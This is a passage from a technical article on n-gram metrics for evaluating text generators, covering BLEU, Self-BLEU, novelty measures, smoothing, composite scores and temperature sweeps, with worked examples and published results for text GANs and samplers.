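where the sum runs over every real text r. It rewards a generator for covering what people write, so a generator that produces only a few kinds of sentence does badly. *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scored 1,000 real texts against 5,000 samples for this measure, and 1,000 samples against 5,000 real texts for ordinary, or forward, BLEU. With bigrams, A covers seven of the ten in the validation text and B covers eight.

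The table compares A and B on bigrams. The last row treats the two validation sentences as if they were training data.

| Measure | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped precision | 10/10 | 7/10 | A |
| Matched unique bigrams | 5 | 6 | B |
| Distinct-2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | B |
| Self-BLEU (lower is better) | 1.0 | 0.2 | B |
| Backward precision | 7/10 | 8/10 | B |
| Novel bigrams | 0/10 | 3/10 | B |

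Real generators can also beat a maximum-likelihood model on forward BLEU and lose to it on backward BLEU. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) tested a text GAN called SAL on COCO image captions. SAL beat a maximum-likelihood model on forward BLEU-2, 0.785 to 0.730, but lost on backward BLEU-2, 0.724 to 0.759. (BLEU-n uses n-grams up to length n.) Tirotta and Lodi (2021) found a larger gap on COCO with *OptAGAN*, which combines pretrained language models with a GAN. It beat the maximum-likelihood model on forward BLEU-4, 0.620 to 0.459, but lost on backward BLEU-4, 0.399 to 0.455. On news sentences, though, OptAGAN led in both directions. Forward BLEU alone would not have shown that both GANs covered less of the real captions than the maximum-likelihood models did.

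### Training text or held-out text

Measuring overlap with training text rewards copying. A program that picked training sentences at random would have a precision of 100%. Against held-out text, its precision would depend on how closely the training sentences resemble new ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained six models on 10,000 COCO captions, then scored them against those captions and against 10,000 test captions. The table gives the BLEU-5 scores, with the relative fall from training to test captions in the last column.

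| Model | Training text | Test text | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGAN | 0.523 | 0.207 | 60% |
| LeakGAN | 0.470 | 0.230 | 51% |
| RankGAN | 0.414 | 0.156 | 62% |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.392 | 0.189 | 52% |
| SeqGAN | 0.348 | 0.180 | 48% |
| MaliGAN | 0.312 | 0.159 | 49% |

When the reference changes from training text to test text, LeakGAN replaces TextGAN in first place and RankGAN drops from third to last. TextGAN's and RankGAN's scores fall more than the others', which suggests that they copied more of the training text, although Zhu and colleagues did not check for copying directly. LeakGAN's lead on test text is uncertain because it is only 0.023, and the SAL study reports variation of 0.01 to 0.03 around its own BLEU-5 scores on COCO captions.

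Held-out text is the better default, but it doesn't solve mode collapse. LeakGAN, which scored best against test text, had the highest Self-BLEU-5 of the six models, at 0.780, compared with 0.408 for the maximum-likelihood model. Developers should also remove held-out texts that duplicate training texts, because a model that copies its training data would match those too.

### Novelty

Unlike overlap metrics, n-gram novelty rewards a generator for n-grams that do not occur in a specified corpus, usually its training data. It is useful for detecting copying, but high novelty does not by itself show that text is good, because random tokens are almost entirely novel.

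RAVEN, a set of analyses that McCoy and colleagues published in 2021, addresses this by comparing generated text with human-written text from the model's test set. For each n, it calculates the share of n-grams in each text that are absent from the training data. The human baseline is essential because almost any sufficiently long n-gram is novel. If the two validation sentences above were the training data, none of A's bigrams would be novel, but half of its 5-grams and all of its 6-grams would be. RAVEN also examines sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues found that models' text was less novel than human text in small-scale structure and at least as novel in large-scale structure, although the models occasionally copied very long passages.

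*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) combines many lengths into a single score, the Creativity Index. It is based on L-uniqueness, the proportion of words in a text that do not belong to any matching n-gram of length L or more. In the toy example, with L = 2, A has no unique words. B has three out of twelve, "a", "cat" and "slept", because the other words of that sentence belong to "on the rug", which does match. With L = 5, A has two unique words, the "rug" at the end of each sentence, and B has seven. The Creativity Index sums L-uniqueness over increasing values of L, from a chosen minimum. The sum needs an upper limit, because every text is fully unique at lengths greater than its own.

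The corpus was RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents, so the search had to be efficient. DJ Search finds the longest matching run of words from each starting point. If the run from the third word to the ninth occurs in the corpus, so does the run from the fourth to the ninth, and the program can continue from there instead of starting again. It needs at most two lookups per word of the text. It can also match close paraphrases by comparing the words' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meanings).

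The matching rule and the corpus both affect the score. For novel writing, Lu and colleagues found that human authors' Creativity Index was 52.2% higher than that of models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 when only exact matches counted, and 102.5% higher when paraphrases counted too. They warn that a model trained on text outside the corpus will look more original than it is. This applied to GPT-4, so they compared its text with a new corpus written by other language models. Before scoring a human text, they also removed web documents that copied, quoted or cited it. This keeps famous books from scoring zero, but it can only raise the human scores.

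*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures degrees of novelty instead of marking each n-gram as novel or not. It estimates each word's probability from how often the word follows the longest matching context in a model's training data, then calculates the perplexity of the whole expression. Higher perplexity means a more novel expression, though expert writers did not find most of the highly novel expressions creative. The training sets held 2.6 trillion and 4.2 trillion tokens. Like RAVEN, this method requires access to the training data, which limits it to open models.

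### Settings that change the score

Short n-grams mostly test word choice, and longer ones test word order. In translation, Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU with short n-grams agreed better with human ratings of adequacy (whether the translation conveys the right content), while BLEU with longer n-grams agreed better with ratings of fluency. They suggested using longer n-grams as systems improve. Open-ended generation has no source text to convey, so the fluency results are more relevant to it.

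Rankings can depend heavily on n. In the Texygen results, TextGAN ranked last of six models on BLEU-2 against training text (0.650) but first on BLEU-5 (0.523), probably because it tends to write short sentences. BLEU's penalty for short text lowers all of TextGAN's scores, but TextGAN's long n-grams match unusually often. In the toy example, B matches more unique n-grams than the other generator for single words (7 to 5), bigrams (6 to 5) and 3-grams (5 to 4), but the two tie at n = 4 and n = 5.

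**The number of samples and the size of the reference.** The direction of these effects follows from the formulas:

| Measure | With more samples | With more reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus-BLEU | No systematic change | Rises |
| Matched unique n-grams | Rises | Rises |
| Distinct-n | Falls | Not applicable |
| Self-BLEU | Rises | Not applicable |
| Backward BLEU | Rises | No systematic change |
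| Share of novel n-grams | No systematic change | Falls |

Self-BLEU and backward BLEU rise because the samples serve as references, so each additional sample offers another chance of a match.

A large reference set also changes what BLEU measures. Consider texts of one word, where P(x) is the probability of word x in real text and Q(x) is its probability under the generator. With a single reference, the expected BLEU is Σ P(x)Q(x) and the expected Self-BLEU is Σ Q(x)². Twice the BLEU minus the Self-BLEU equals

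Σ P(x)² − Σ ( P(x) − Q(x) )²

which is highest when the generator matches the real frequencies exactly. With 1,000 references, however, a word that makes up 1% of real text finds a match more than 99.99% of the time, and so does a word that makes up 10%. BLEU can then no longer tell a generator that uses these words in the right proportions from one that doesn't. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (2020) concludes that, with reference sets of the usual size, BLEU and Self-BLEU together do not correspond to a measure of distance between generated and real text.

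**Text length.** Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses a correction called expectation-adjusted distinct. This divides the number of unique n-grams by the number expected if all possible n-grams were equally likely:

V × ( 1 − ((V − 1)/V)ᴺ )

where V is the number of possible n-grams and N is the number in the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 100,000 tokens, the expected number of unique single tokens is about 43,200, so the correction makes a large difference. For bigrams, V is 2.5 billion, and the expected number of unique ones is within about two of N. The corrected score is then almost identical to distinct-2, and the effect of length remains.

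A simpler solution is to compare texts of similar length. Nadeem and colleagues kept only completions of 40 to 50 tokens and applied the same limits to their real text.

N-gram scores depend on tokenisation. If a program splits text only at spaces, "rug." and "rug" are different tokens, so adding a full stop to each of A's sentences would cut its bigram precision from 10/10 to 8/10. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that normalising punctuation and splitting text more aggressively raised BLEU by several points for the same translations. In an example from *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), which covers generating comments for code, changing the tokenisation moved one version of BLEU by more than 15 points and another by nearly 40.

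Even standard packages can give different BLEU scores for the same text. Buzzard (2025), in *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models*, scored one set of outputs from the diffusion model DiffuSeq and got a BLEU-4 of 22.92 with sacreBLEU and 20.37 with NLTK. According to *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), which introduced sacreBLEU, such differences are often much larger than the gains that papers report for new methods. It recommends that researchers let the scoring program tokenise the reference text and report all their settings, including the treatment of capital letters, the number of references, the smoothing method and the software version.

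**Smoothing.** A text with no matching 4-gram has a 4-gram precision of zero, which makes its whole BLEU-4 score zero. Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive number, and the choice of number matters. B's sentence "a cat slept on the rug" has precisions of 4/6, 2/5, 1/4 and 0/3 for n = 1 to 4. Its BLEU-4 score is

- 0 without smoothing;
- 0.22 if 0.1 replaces the zero match count;
- 0.43 if we add one to the matches and the totals for n = 2 to 4.

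Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. All of them improved agreement with human judgements of single translations, but when scores were averaged over a whole test set, the choice of method made little difference to how well BLEU ranked translation systems. The choice may matter more for Self-BLEU over a handful of short samples, where zero matches are common and much of the score comes from smoothing.

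### Self-BLEU has no standard implementation

Buzzard could not find a standard implementation of Self-BLEU and saw "very significant differences" between the versions in different papers. Buzzard also reports that the original code includes each sample among its own references, "possibly erroneously", which produces very high scores. Any text matches itself perfectly, so if every sample is its own reference, every generator scores exactly 1, including A and B.

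It is unclear which published results this affects. The scores in the Texygen paper range from 0.408 to 0.966, so they can't come from a calculation in which every sample was its own reference. Nadeem and colleagues' formula has the same flaw, since it uses one set as both samples and references, but their scores vary with the sampling settings, so their code presumably did something else. The SAL study reports another fault in the official code, which keeps the reference set fixed after the first call. A developer who tracks Self-BLEU during training could be comparing new samples with old ones.

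Other differences are deliberate. Texygen compares each sample with the rest of a collection, but many recent studies compare several responses to the same prompt. Buzzard used five responses, and *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* uses ten. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) also compares responses to one prompt, but counts n-grams of the base model's tokens instead of words. *ReviewAgents* (2025), on AI-written reviews of research papers, compares each text with only one other. Scores from these studies are not comparable, because a sample with more references has more chances to match.

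*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) removes duplicate responses before it calculates diversity. Under this rule, A would have only one sentence left and nothing to compare it with, so its score would be missing and the average would leave out the worst possible case of mode collapse.

How researchers divide long texts into samples also affects Self-BLEU. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) studies a language model's text after nine rounds of training on its own output. When the texts were split at line breaks, Self-BLEU changed by less than 0.024, rising in some of the five runs and falling in others. When they were split into 50-token windows, it fell in all five runs, which would normally mean greater diversity, even though the number of distinct tokens in the same texts had dropped by about 43%.

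Three tests will catch the faults in the code:

1. Score two sentences that have no words in common. The result should be zero, or close to it with smoothing. A score of 1 means that the code compares each sample with itself.
2. Score two identical sentences. The result should be 1, and a missing value means that the code removes duplicates.
3. Score two different files one after the other, then restart the program and score the second file alone. If its score changes, the code has kept the references from the first file.

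## Combining the counts with a geometric average

The ranking of two generators can reverse between 2-grams and 4-grams, so a developer choosing among hundreds of models usually wants a single score. BLEU and the MaskGAN heuristic both compute one with a geometric average. With an arithmetic average of the same scores, a different model can rank first.

### BLEU's full formula

For a text of c tokens and a reference of r tokens,

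BLEU = BP × exp( w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + w_N ln p_N )

BP = min( 1, exp(1 − r/c) )

where pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams and the weights w add up to one. The usual choice is N = 4 with each weight at 1/4. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a system could get a high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. A text of 8 tokens with a reference of 10 has a penalty of exp(−0.25), which cuts its score by 22%. When there are many references, r is normally the length of the one closest in length to the text. A large body of real text nearly always contains a sentence of the same length, so in corpus-BLEU the penalty mostly affects samples shorter than almost anything people write.

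With equal weights, the exponent is the average of the logarithms, and

exp( (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N ) = (p₁ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

so apart from the brevity penalty, BLEU is the geometric average of the precisions.

Papineni and colleagues averaged logarithms because precision falls roughly exponentially as n grows. Caccia and colleagues scored real news sentences against other real news sentences and got 0.86 for BLEU-2, 0.61 for BLEU-3, 0.38 for BLEU-4 and 0.23 for BLEU-5. If these scores belonged to one text, its precision would be about 0.31 for 3-grams, 0.09 for 4-grams and 0.03 for 5-grams, though this is only a rough guide because the scores are averages over many sentences. A 5-gram precision of 0.03 would barely affect an ordinary average.

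### Geometric and arithmetic averages

Suppose two generators have these scores for three lengths of n-gram:

| | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Geometric average | Arithmetic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generator | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.317 | 0.433 |
| Second generator | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.363 | 0.400 |

The first generator has the higher arithmetic average, because its lead of 0.20 on 2-grams is larger than its deficit of 0.10 on 4-grams. The second has the higher geometric average, because that comparison depends on the ratios between scores. Its 2-gram score is three quarters of the first generator's and its 4-gram score is twice as high, so its geometric average is ∛(0.75 × 2) times the first generator's, or about 14% higher.

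A 10% improvement in any one of the three scores raises the geometric average by 3.2%. But a 10% improvement in the first generator's 2-gram score raises the arithmetic average eight times as much as a 10% improvement in its 4-gram score.

Giving every n-gram length equal weight makes the geometric average sensitive to chance, because long n-grams produce the fewest matches and so the noisiest scores. If the second generator's 4-gram score came from 20 matches in 100, chance alone would typically move that score by about four matches, or 20%, and the geometric average by about 6%. The same four-match change in its 2-gram score would move the average by less than 3%.

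### One zero makes the whole score zero

A generator with scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0 has a geometric average of 0, so it ranks below one with scores of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, whose average is 0.022. Zeros are rare when a program pools thousands of samples, since at least one 4-gram will match somewhere. Chen and Cherry point out that BLEU's designers meant it for whole documents, where it needs no smoothing. But corpus-BLEU scores each sample separately, so zeros are common.

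Without smoothing, BLEU can't rank two sentences that both score zero, even if one is much better. Chen and Cherry measured how well BLEU agreed with human judges on which of two translations into English was better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. BLEU scored 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with their seven smoothing methods.

Smoothing can also favour short texts. Suppose a program replaces a zero match count with 0.1. A 6-token sample has three 4-grams, so its smoothed precision is 0.1/3, or 0.033. A 40-token sample has 37, so its smoothed precision is 0.0027. If their other precisions are equal, the short sample's BLEU-4 is 87% higher, although neither sample has a matching 4-gram. One of Chen and Cherry's methods reduces the substitute count for shorter texts to correct for this.

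### Rescaling, and when it changes the ranking

Suppose held-out real text scores 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20 on the three n-gram lengths, and a developer divides each generator's scores by these to express them as a share of the real-text scores. The arithmetic averages become 0.73 for the first generator and 0.82 for the second, which reverses their order. The geometric averages become 0.71 and 0.81, so the second generator is still 14% ahead.

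Dividing one component by the same number for every generator divides every geometric average by the same factor, so the ranking of generators doesn't change. For example, Fedus and colleagues used the geometric average of raw counts of matched unique n-grams. Dividing each count by the number of distinct n-grams in the validation text would give the same ranking.

The property no longer holds when each generator has its own denominator. In the earlier comparison, toy generator A writes "the cat sat on the rug" twice, and toy generator B writes "the dog sat on the mat" and "a cat slept on the rug". For n = 2, 3 and 4, A matches 5, 4 and 3 unique n-grams of the validation text, and B matches 6, 5 and 3. The table shows three geometric averages of these counts.

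| Each count divided by | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.91 | 4.48 |
| Distinct n-grams in the validation text | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Distinct n-grams in the generator's own samples | 1.00 | 0.59 |

B scores higher on the raw counts, but not after each generator's count is divided by its own number of distinct n-grams, which is 5, 4 and 3 for A and 9, 8 and 6 for B. The number of distinct n-grams reflects variety, so dividing by it penalises B for writing two different sentences. Both versions are valid but measure different things, and a paper that reports only "the geometric average of n-gram overlap" could mean either.

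### Adding diversity to the score

A geometric average can also merge quality with diversity. One candidate is

composite = √( BLEU-5 × (1 − Self-BLEU-5) )

which is zero for a generator that only ever writes one sentence, however good the sentence is. Caccia and colleagues published both ingredients for the EMNLP2017 News dataset. They did not combine them, and the last column below is a new calculation from their rounded figures.

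| Text | BLEU-5 | Self-BLEU-5 | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood model, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.435 |
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.418 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.364 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.256 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.251 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.245 |
| TextGAN | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.072 |

The composite sensibly ranks TextGAN last, since TextGAN's samples are nearly identical to one another. But it also ranks a language model above real text. The model's BLEU-5 is 39% higher than that of real text and its diversity term is 22% lower, so its composite is 4% higher. Rounding can't explain the gap, because the unrounded composite would be at most 0.424 for real text and at least 0.429 for the model.

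The result depends on n. With BLEU-4 and Self-BLEU-4, real text leads by 0.485 to 0.457, and with shorter n-grams its lead is larger. On COCO image captions, though, Caccia and colleagues' maximum-likelihood model has a higher composite than real captions at every n from 2 to 5. At n = 3 the scores are 0.382 and 0.364. (At n = 2 and n = 5 the gaps are small enough to come from rounding.)

So a developer who tunes a generator to maximise this composite may move it away from human writing, though the samples might become more readable. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that their model's BLEU matched that of real news text, the sentences were sometimes grammatical but made little sense. To get consistently high-quality samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text.

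### When a combined score measures distance from real text

A combined score could be built to peak at real text. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* works out when this happens. Let P(x) be the probability of a text x in real writing and Q(x) its probability under the generator. The paper defines quality and diversity as

quality = Σ Q(x) f(P(x))

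diversity = Σ g(Q(x))

where f increases with probability and g is strictly concave, so that spreading probability more evenly raises diversity. Real text should be a Pareto optimum, meaning that no generator can beat it on one measure without losing on the other. The paper proves that this holds for every possible P only if g is the integral of f multiplied by a negative constant, plus a term proportional to Q(x). In that case, some weighted sum of quality and diversity has its maximum at Q = P, and the amount by which a generator falls short is a measure of its distance from real text.

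The clearest example takes f as the logarithm and uses entropy for diversity. Then

Σ Q(x) ln P(x) − Σ Q(x) ln Q(x) = −KL(Q‖P)

which is zero when the generator matches real text and negative otherwise. This is the formula for generative perplexity rearranged, with real text in place of the scorer. The weights must be equal. If quality counts double, the best generator has probabilities proportional to P(x)², so three texts with real probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would ideally appear with probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

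Nobody knows P(x) for whole texts, so the paper recommends a pair that works with n-gram frequencies. Quality is Σ P(g)Q(g), where P(g) and Q(g) are the shares of n-gram g among all the n-grams in real and generated text. Diversity is −Σ Q(g)². As with BLEU and Self-BLEU on one-word texts with a single reference, twice the quality plus the diversity falls short of its maximum by

Σ ( P(g) − Q(g) )²

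The toy generators A and B both have a bigram distance of 0.06. A loses points for repetition, and B loses the same number for bigrams that the validation text lacks.

#### BLEU with Self-BLEU fails the test

The paper then tested BLEU and Self-BLEU on 50,000 captions and 50,000 sentences from European Parliament debates, with reference sets of the same size. It built a generator that usually copies a random sentence from the reference set and otherwise writes a string of random tokens. The copied sentences get a perfect BLEU score, and the random strings lower both BLEU and Self-BLEU.

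At the same Self-BLEU as real text, this generator's BLEU-2 was higher by 0.032 on captions and 0.034 on the debates, and its BLEU-4 was higher by 0.162 and 0.211. Many reported differences between models are smaller, so the paper advises against using BLEU and Self-BLEU together. A real generator has no access to the reference set and could not exploit the weakness this way. But even without that access, the maximum-likelihood model on the COCO captions matched or beat real text on Self-BLEU at n = 3 and n = 4, with BLEU only 0.01 lower.

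The recommended pair did much better on the same test. The gap between the constructed generator and real text was at most 0.22% of the full range of quality scores, compared with 3.2% to 21.1% for BLEU and Self-BLEU. The gap grew with n, so the paper advises using 2-grams or 3-grams.

#### Multiplying a good pair

The theorem covers weighted sums of quality and diversity, but their geometric average can be higher for a generator that doesn't match real writing than for one that does. Suppose real writing consists of two texts, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Quality is again Σ PQ, and we measure diversity as 1 − Σ Q² because the geometric average needs positive numbers. A generator that matches real writing has a quality of 0.82 and a diversity of 0.18, for a geometric average of 0.38. One that writes the common text only 65% of the time has a quality of 0.62 and a diversity of 0.46,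 for a geometric average of 0.53.

The geometric average scores the wrong generator higher because diversity is so low in real writing that a small absolute increase in it is a large proportional gain. The weighted sum, 2 Σ PQ − Σ Q², scores the generator that matches real writing at 0.82 and the other at 0.69. A geometric average is therefore reasonable for combining precisions at several lengths, but not for combining quality with diversity when the goal is to find the generator closest to real text.

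### Composites in recent work

Researchers still combine quality and diversity into single scores. *DIVERGE* (2026), which covers systems that answer open-ended questions from retrieved documents, uses a harmonic mean, which, like the geometric average, is zero if either score is zero. It first rescales each score to between 0 and 1 for each question by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range.

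Subtracting a minimum is not the harmless kind of rescaling. Suppose one system has a quality of 0.6 and a diversity of 0.4, and another has the reverse. If the minimum and maximum come from the systems being compared, a third system can decide which of the two wins:

| Third system (quality, diversity) | First system's harmonic mean | Second system's harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
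| 0, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The third system is worse than both others on both measures in each case. Choosing fixed minimum and maximum values before the comparison avoids the problem.

In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) propose Q*Text, a weighted arithmetic average of coherence, diversity and generative perplexity. An arithmetic average can stay high even when one component is terrible, so they multiply each term by a penalty that shrinks it as the value moves away from a target. They fitted the nine weights, targets and penalty strengths to match human ratings as closely as possible. This is better than guessing the weights, but they warn that the fitted values may not suit other settings.

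The three components don't measure factual accuracy. In one example, a human continuation of a Wikipedia passage about a military officer scored 87.33, and a GPT2-XL continuation scored 86.69 although it gave the officer a later career as a consultant to the US National Reconnaissance Office.

Garces Arias and colleagues also tried to rank 354 combinations of model and decoding settings without merging the metrics. One combination beat another only if no metric disagreed. In most of the 124,962 comparisons, the metrics contradicted each other or tied. The researchers acknowledge that a single score can hide such trade-offs.

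Some composites reward a generator that writes only two texts. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proves this for any two scores that grade one sample at a time, such as BLEU against real text and the unigram entropy within a sample. If every possible text is plotted as a point, with one score on each axis, a generator's average scores are a weighted average of these points. The best achievable combinations therefore lie on the outer edge of the cloud, which is made of corners and the straight lines between them. A geometric average increases with both scores, so its maximum is also on that edge, where a generator can reach any position by mixing at most two texts. The result does not apply to self-BLEU, which compares samples with one another.

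Amin and colleagues have an LLM judge read eight samples at a time, and they report quality and diversity separately. Their diversity score still multiplies the share of usable samples by a measure of how evenly those samples are spread over different kinds of content. Eight usable samples split evenly between two kinds score 3.33 out of 10, the same as four usable samples of four different kinds plus four unusable ones. The first generator needs more variety and the second needs fewer failures, so a developer has to see both factors or compare generators over a range of temperatures, as Caccia and colleagues did.

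## Comparing generators at equal diversity

Suppose a language model sampled at temperature 1.0 has a BLEU of 0.20 and a Self-BLEU of 0.30, and a GAN has 0.27 and 0.45. The GAN's samples share more n-grams with real text, but also more with one another, so these scores don't settle which generator is better. The language model's scores also depend on its temperature:

| Temperature | Self-BLEU | BLEU |
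|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The GAN's Self-BLEU of 0.45 is a third of the way from 0.40 to 0.55. At the same Self-BLEU, the language model's BLEU would be about 0.28 + 0.08/3, or 0.31, which is higher than the GAN's 0.27. The GAN looked better on BLEU only because its output was less diverse.

A generator's quality and diversity scores form a curve as its sampling temperature varies, so comparing two models by one score each compares arbitrary points on their curves. In 2018, Caccia and colleagues proposed comparing the whole curves, using a procedure they call a temperature sweep.

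### How to run a sweep

1. Give every generator the same prompts, text lengths, tokenisation and reference text, and the same number of tuning runs.

2. Choose the temperatures. Start at 1.0 and go down in small steps. Caccia and colleagues saw no value in going higher for a maximum-likelihood model, because its training doesn't make it less varied than real text. They adjusted the other models until their diversity was similar.

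3. Draw the same number of texts at every temperature. Self-BLEU rises with the number of samples, so unequal sets would shift the curves.

4. Compute a quality score and a diversity score for each set, and for a set of real texts of the same size.

5. Plot each set as a point, with quality on one axis and diversity on the other, and join each generator's points.

6. Pick a level of diversity, such as that of real text, and compare the generators' quality there. If a curve has no point near that level, sample again at a temperature in between.

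7. If one curve is better throughout, that generator wins. If the curves cross, there is no overall winner, and the choice depends on how much diversity the application needs.

The temperature range needs a lower limit because every generator eventually collapses as temperature falls. In Caccia and colleagues' examples from a news model, sentences had broken syntax at temperature 2.0, were grammatical but often incoherent at 1.0, and were good and still varied at 0.7. At 0, the model wrote the same sentence about a company's share price every time. They trained a new language model on the samples and tested it on real text, which gives the Reverse LM score. They set the limit where this new model predicted real text no better than simple word counts. The maximum-likelihood model reached that point at a temperature below 0.5.

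Temperature should change only at sampling time. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in their training temperature, and those trained at higher temperatures adapted to them and became less diverse when sampled normally. Some generators have other sources of randomness. FM-GAN draws random noise before its first word, so its output still varied at temperature 0, and the researchers had to reduce the noise as well.

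Anyone who needs a single number can use the area under the curve, as Caccia and colleagues suggest. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses it to choose settings for several sampling methods. But the area depends on the range of temperatures tested, and it doesn't show whether two generators' curves cross.

### Text GANs against a tuned language model

Caccia and colleagues first used synthetic data, written by a small neural network with random weights. Because this network, the oracle, gives an exact probability for any text, they could score samples by their average negative log-likelihood under it. Lower is better. The GAN scores come from the papers that introduced each model:

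| Generator | Score under the oracle |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The maximum-likelihood model has the worst oracle score in the table at temperature 1.0, but at 0.4 it beats every GAN without further training. It scores best at 0.001, where it generates the same sequence repeatedly, so the oracle score does not measure diversity.

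They then added a diversity measure, the probability that each generator assigns to held-out text from the oracle, and varied the sampling temperatures. The maximum-likelihood model beat SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN along the whole quality-diversity curve, but only tied with CoT, an alternative training method whose objective is close to maximum likelihood.

On real news text, maximum likelihood beat all the GANs, including CoT, at every level of diversity. This held both for BLEU with Self-BLEU and for the Reverse LM score paired with a score like generative perplexity. SeqGAN, LeakGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN appear in the news comparison as single published points rather than full curves, and the LeakGAN result in the table of composites above is one of these points. On COCO captions, the maximum-likelihood model and LeakGAN have the same BLEU for every n from 2 to 5, so we can compare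 their diversity directly. Maximum likelihood had the lower Self-BLEU at each n, with 0.38 against 0.51 at n = 5.

RL-GAN lost to the maximum-likelihood model despite a larger tuning budget, which makes the result stronger. The researchers built RL-GAN by combining improvements from several earlier papers, and they ran 300 trials of it on each dataset, compared with 50 for the maximum-likelihood model. More trials help by luck alone. If a method's results scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 50 trials will typically be about 0.022 above that average, and the best of 300 about 0.029.

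The best versions of RL-GAN had the lowest learning rates and a good deal of maximum-likelihood pretraining, so they changed least from their starting point. Entropy fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began. Much of the apparent gain from this training could therefore have been a loss of diversity, which lowering the temperature would produce without further training.

This undermines earlier claims for text GANs that rest on quality scores alone, but it doesn't refute each one. Caccia and colleagues did not include MaskGAN in their temperature sweeps. RL-GAN borrowed MaskGAN's token-by-token loss and the critic that reduces the variance of the training signal, but it did not learn by filling in blanks. Raters of IMDB reviews preferred MaskGAN to the plain language model, but MaskGAN's samples also repeated more 4-grams. A fair test would lower the language model's temperature until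 its samples repeated as many 4-grams as MaskGAN's, then collect the ratings again. Without that test, MaskGAN's lead could be due to better writing, narrower output or both.

### Unequal tuning in recent work

Min-p is a sampling method that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. Its inventors claimed that it improves both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that one of the original comparisons included about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling (top-p), and about ten times as many as for temperature alone.

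To remove this advantage, Schaeffer and colleagues ran several samplers on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, at 31 temperatures and up to six further settings each. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each sampler, kept the best score, and averaged it over 150 repetitions. At equal N, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. When they changed the format of the prompts, min-p did better for 2 of 12 models. The same method works with any score, including measures of story quality, though this experiment tested only maths accuracy.

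Min-p's inventors ran a second human study, in which min-p beat the other samplers at some settings. But min-p scored lower on both quality and diversity at those settings than it did at others. At temperature 2, for example, it beat the other samplers, but its text was better and more varied at temperature 1. Its lead at such settings is of little use, because users would have no reason to choose them.

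### Sweeping other sampling methods

Temperature is only one way to trade diversity for quality. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. Nadeem and colleagues tested all three methods at a range of settings with a small GPT-2 model they had fine-tuned on news. The model continued the first ten tokens of real articles, and they computed corpus-BLEU and Self-BLEU on 10,000 samples for each setting.

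The three curves were almost the same. Combining the methods did not help, since top-k with k = 500 and a temperature of 0.8 scored nearly the same as top-k alone with k = 30. So for a model of this kind, a developer can use whichever method is convenient, as long as all the generators are compared over their full range.

All three methods make the next-token distribution less random and preserve the relative gaps between the log-probabilities of the tokens they keep. Samplers that Nadeem and colleagues designed to lack either property did much worse. One raised the temperature whenever the model gave one token a very high probability, and its text lacked basic sentence structure.

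They then checked the result with 602 crowdworkers, who rated from 0 to 5 how likely each text was to appear in a news article. Each setting had 200 samples with 25 raters per sample, and the researchers averaged the scores of the 20 raters who took longest. At equal diversity, the three methods again received similar ratings. The raters judged only quality, because people find it hard to judge the diversity of a large set of texts, so the researchers measured diversity by the entropy of 3-grams in 50,000 samples. The texts were only 40 to 50 tokens long, too short to reveal problems that build up over a page.

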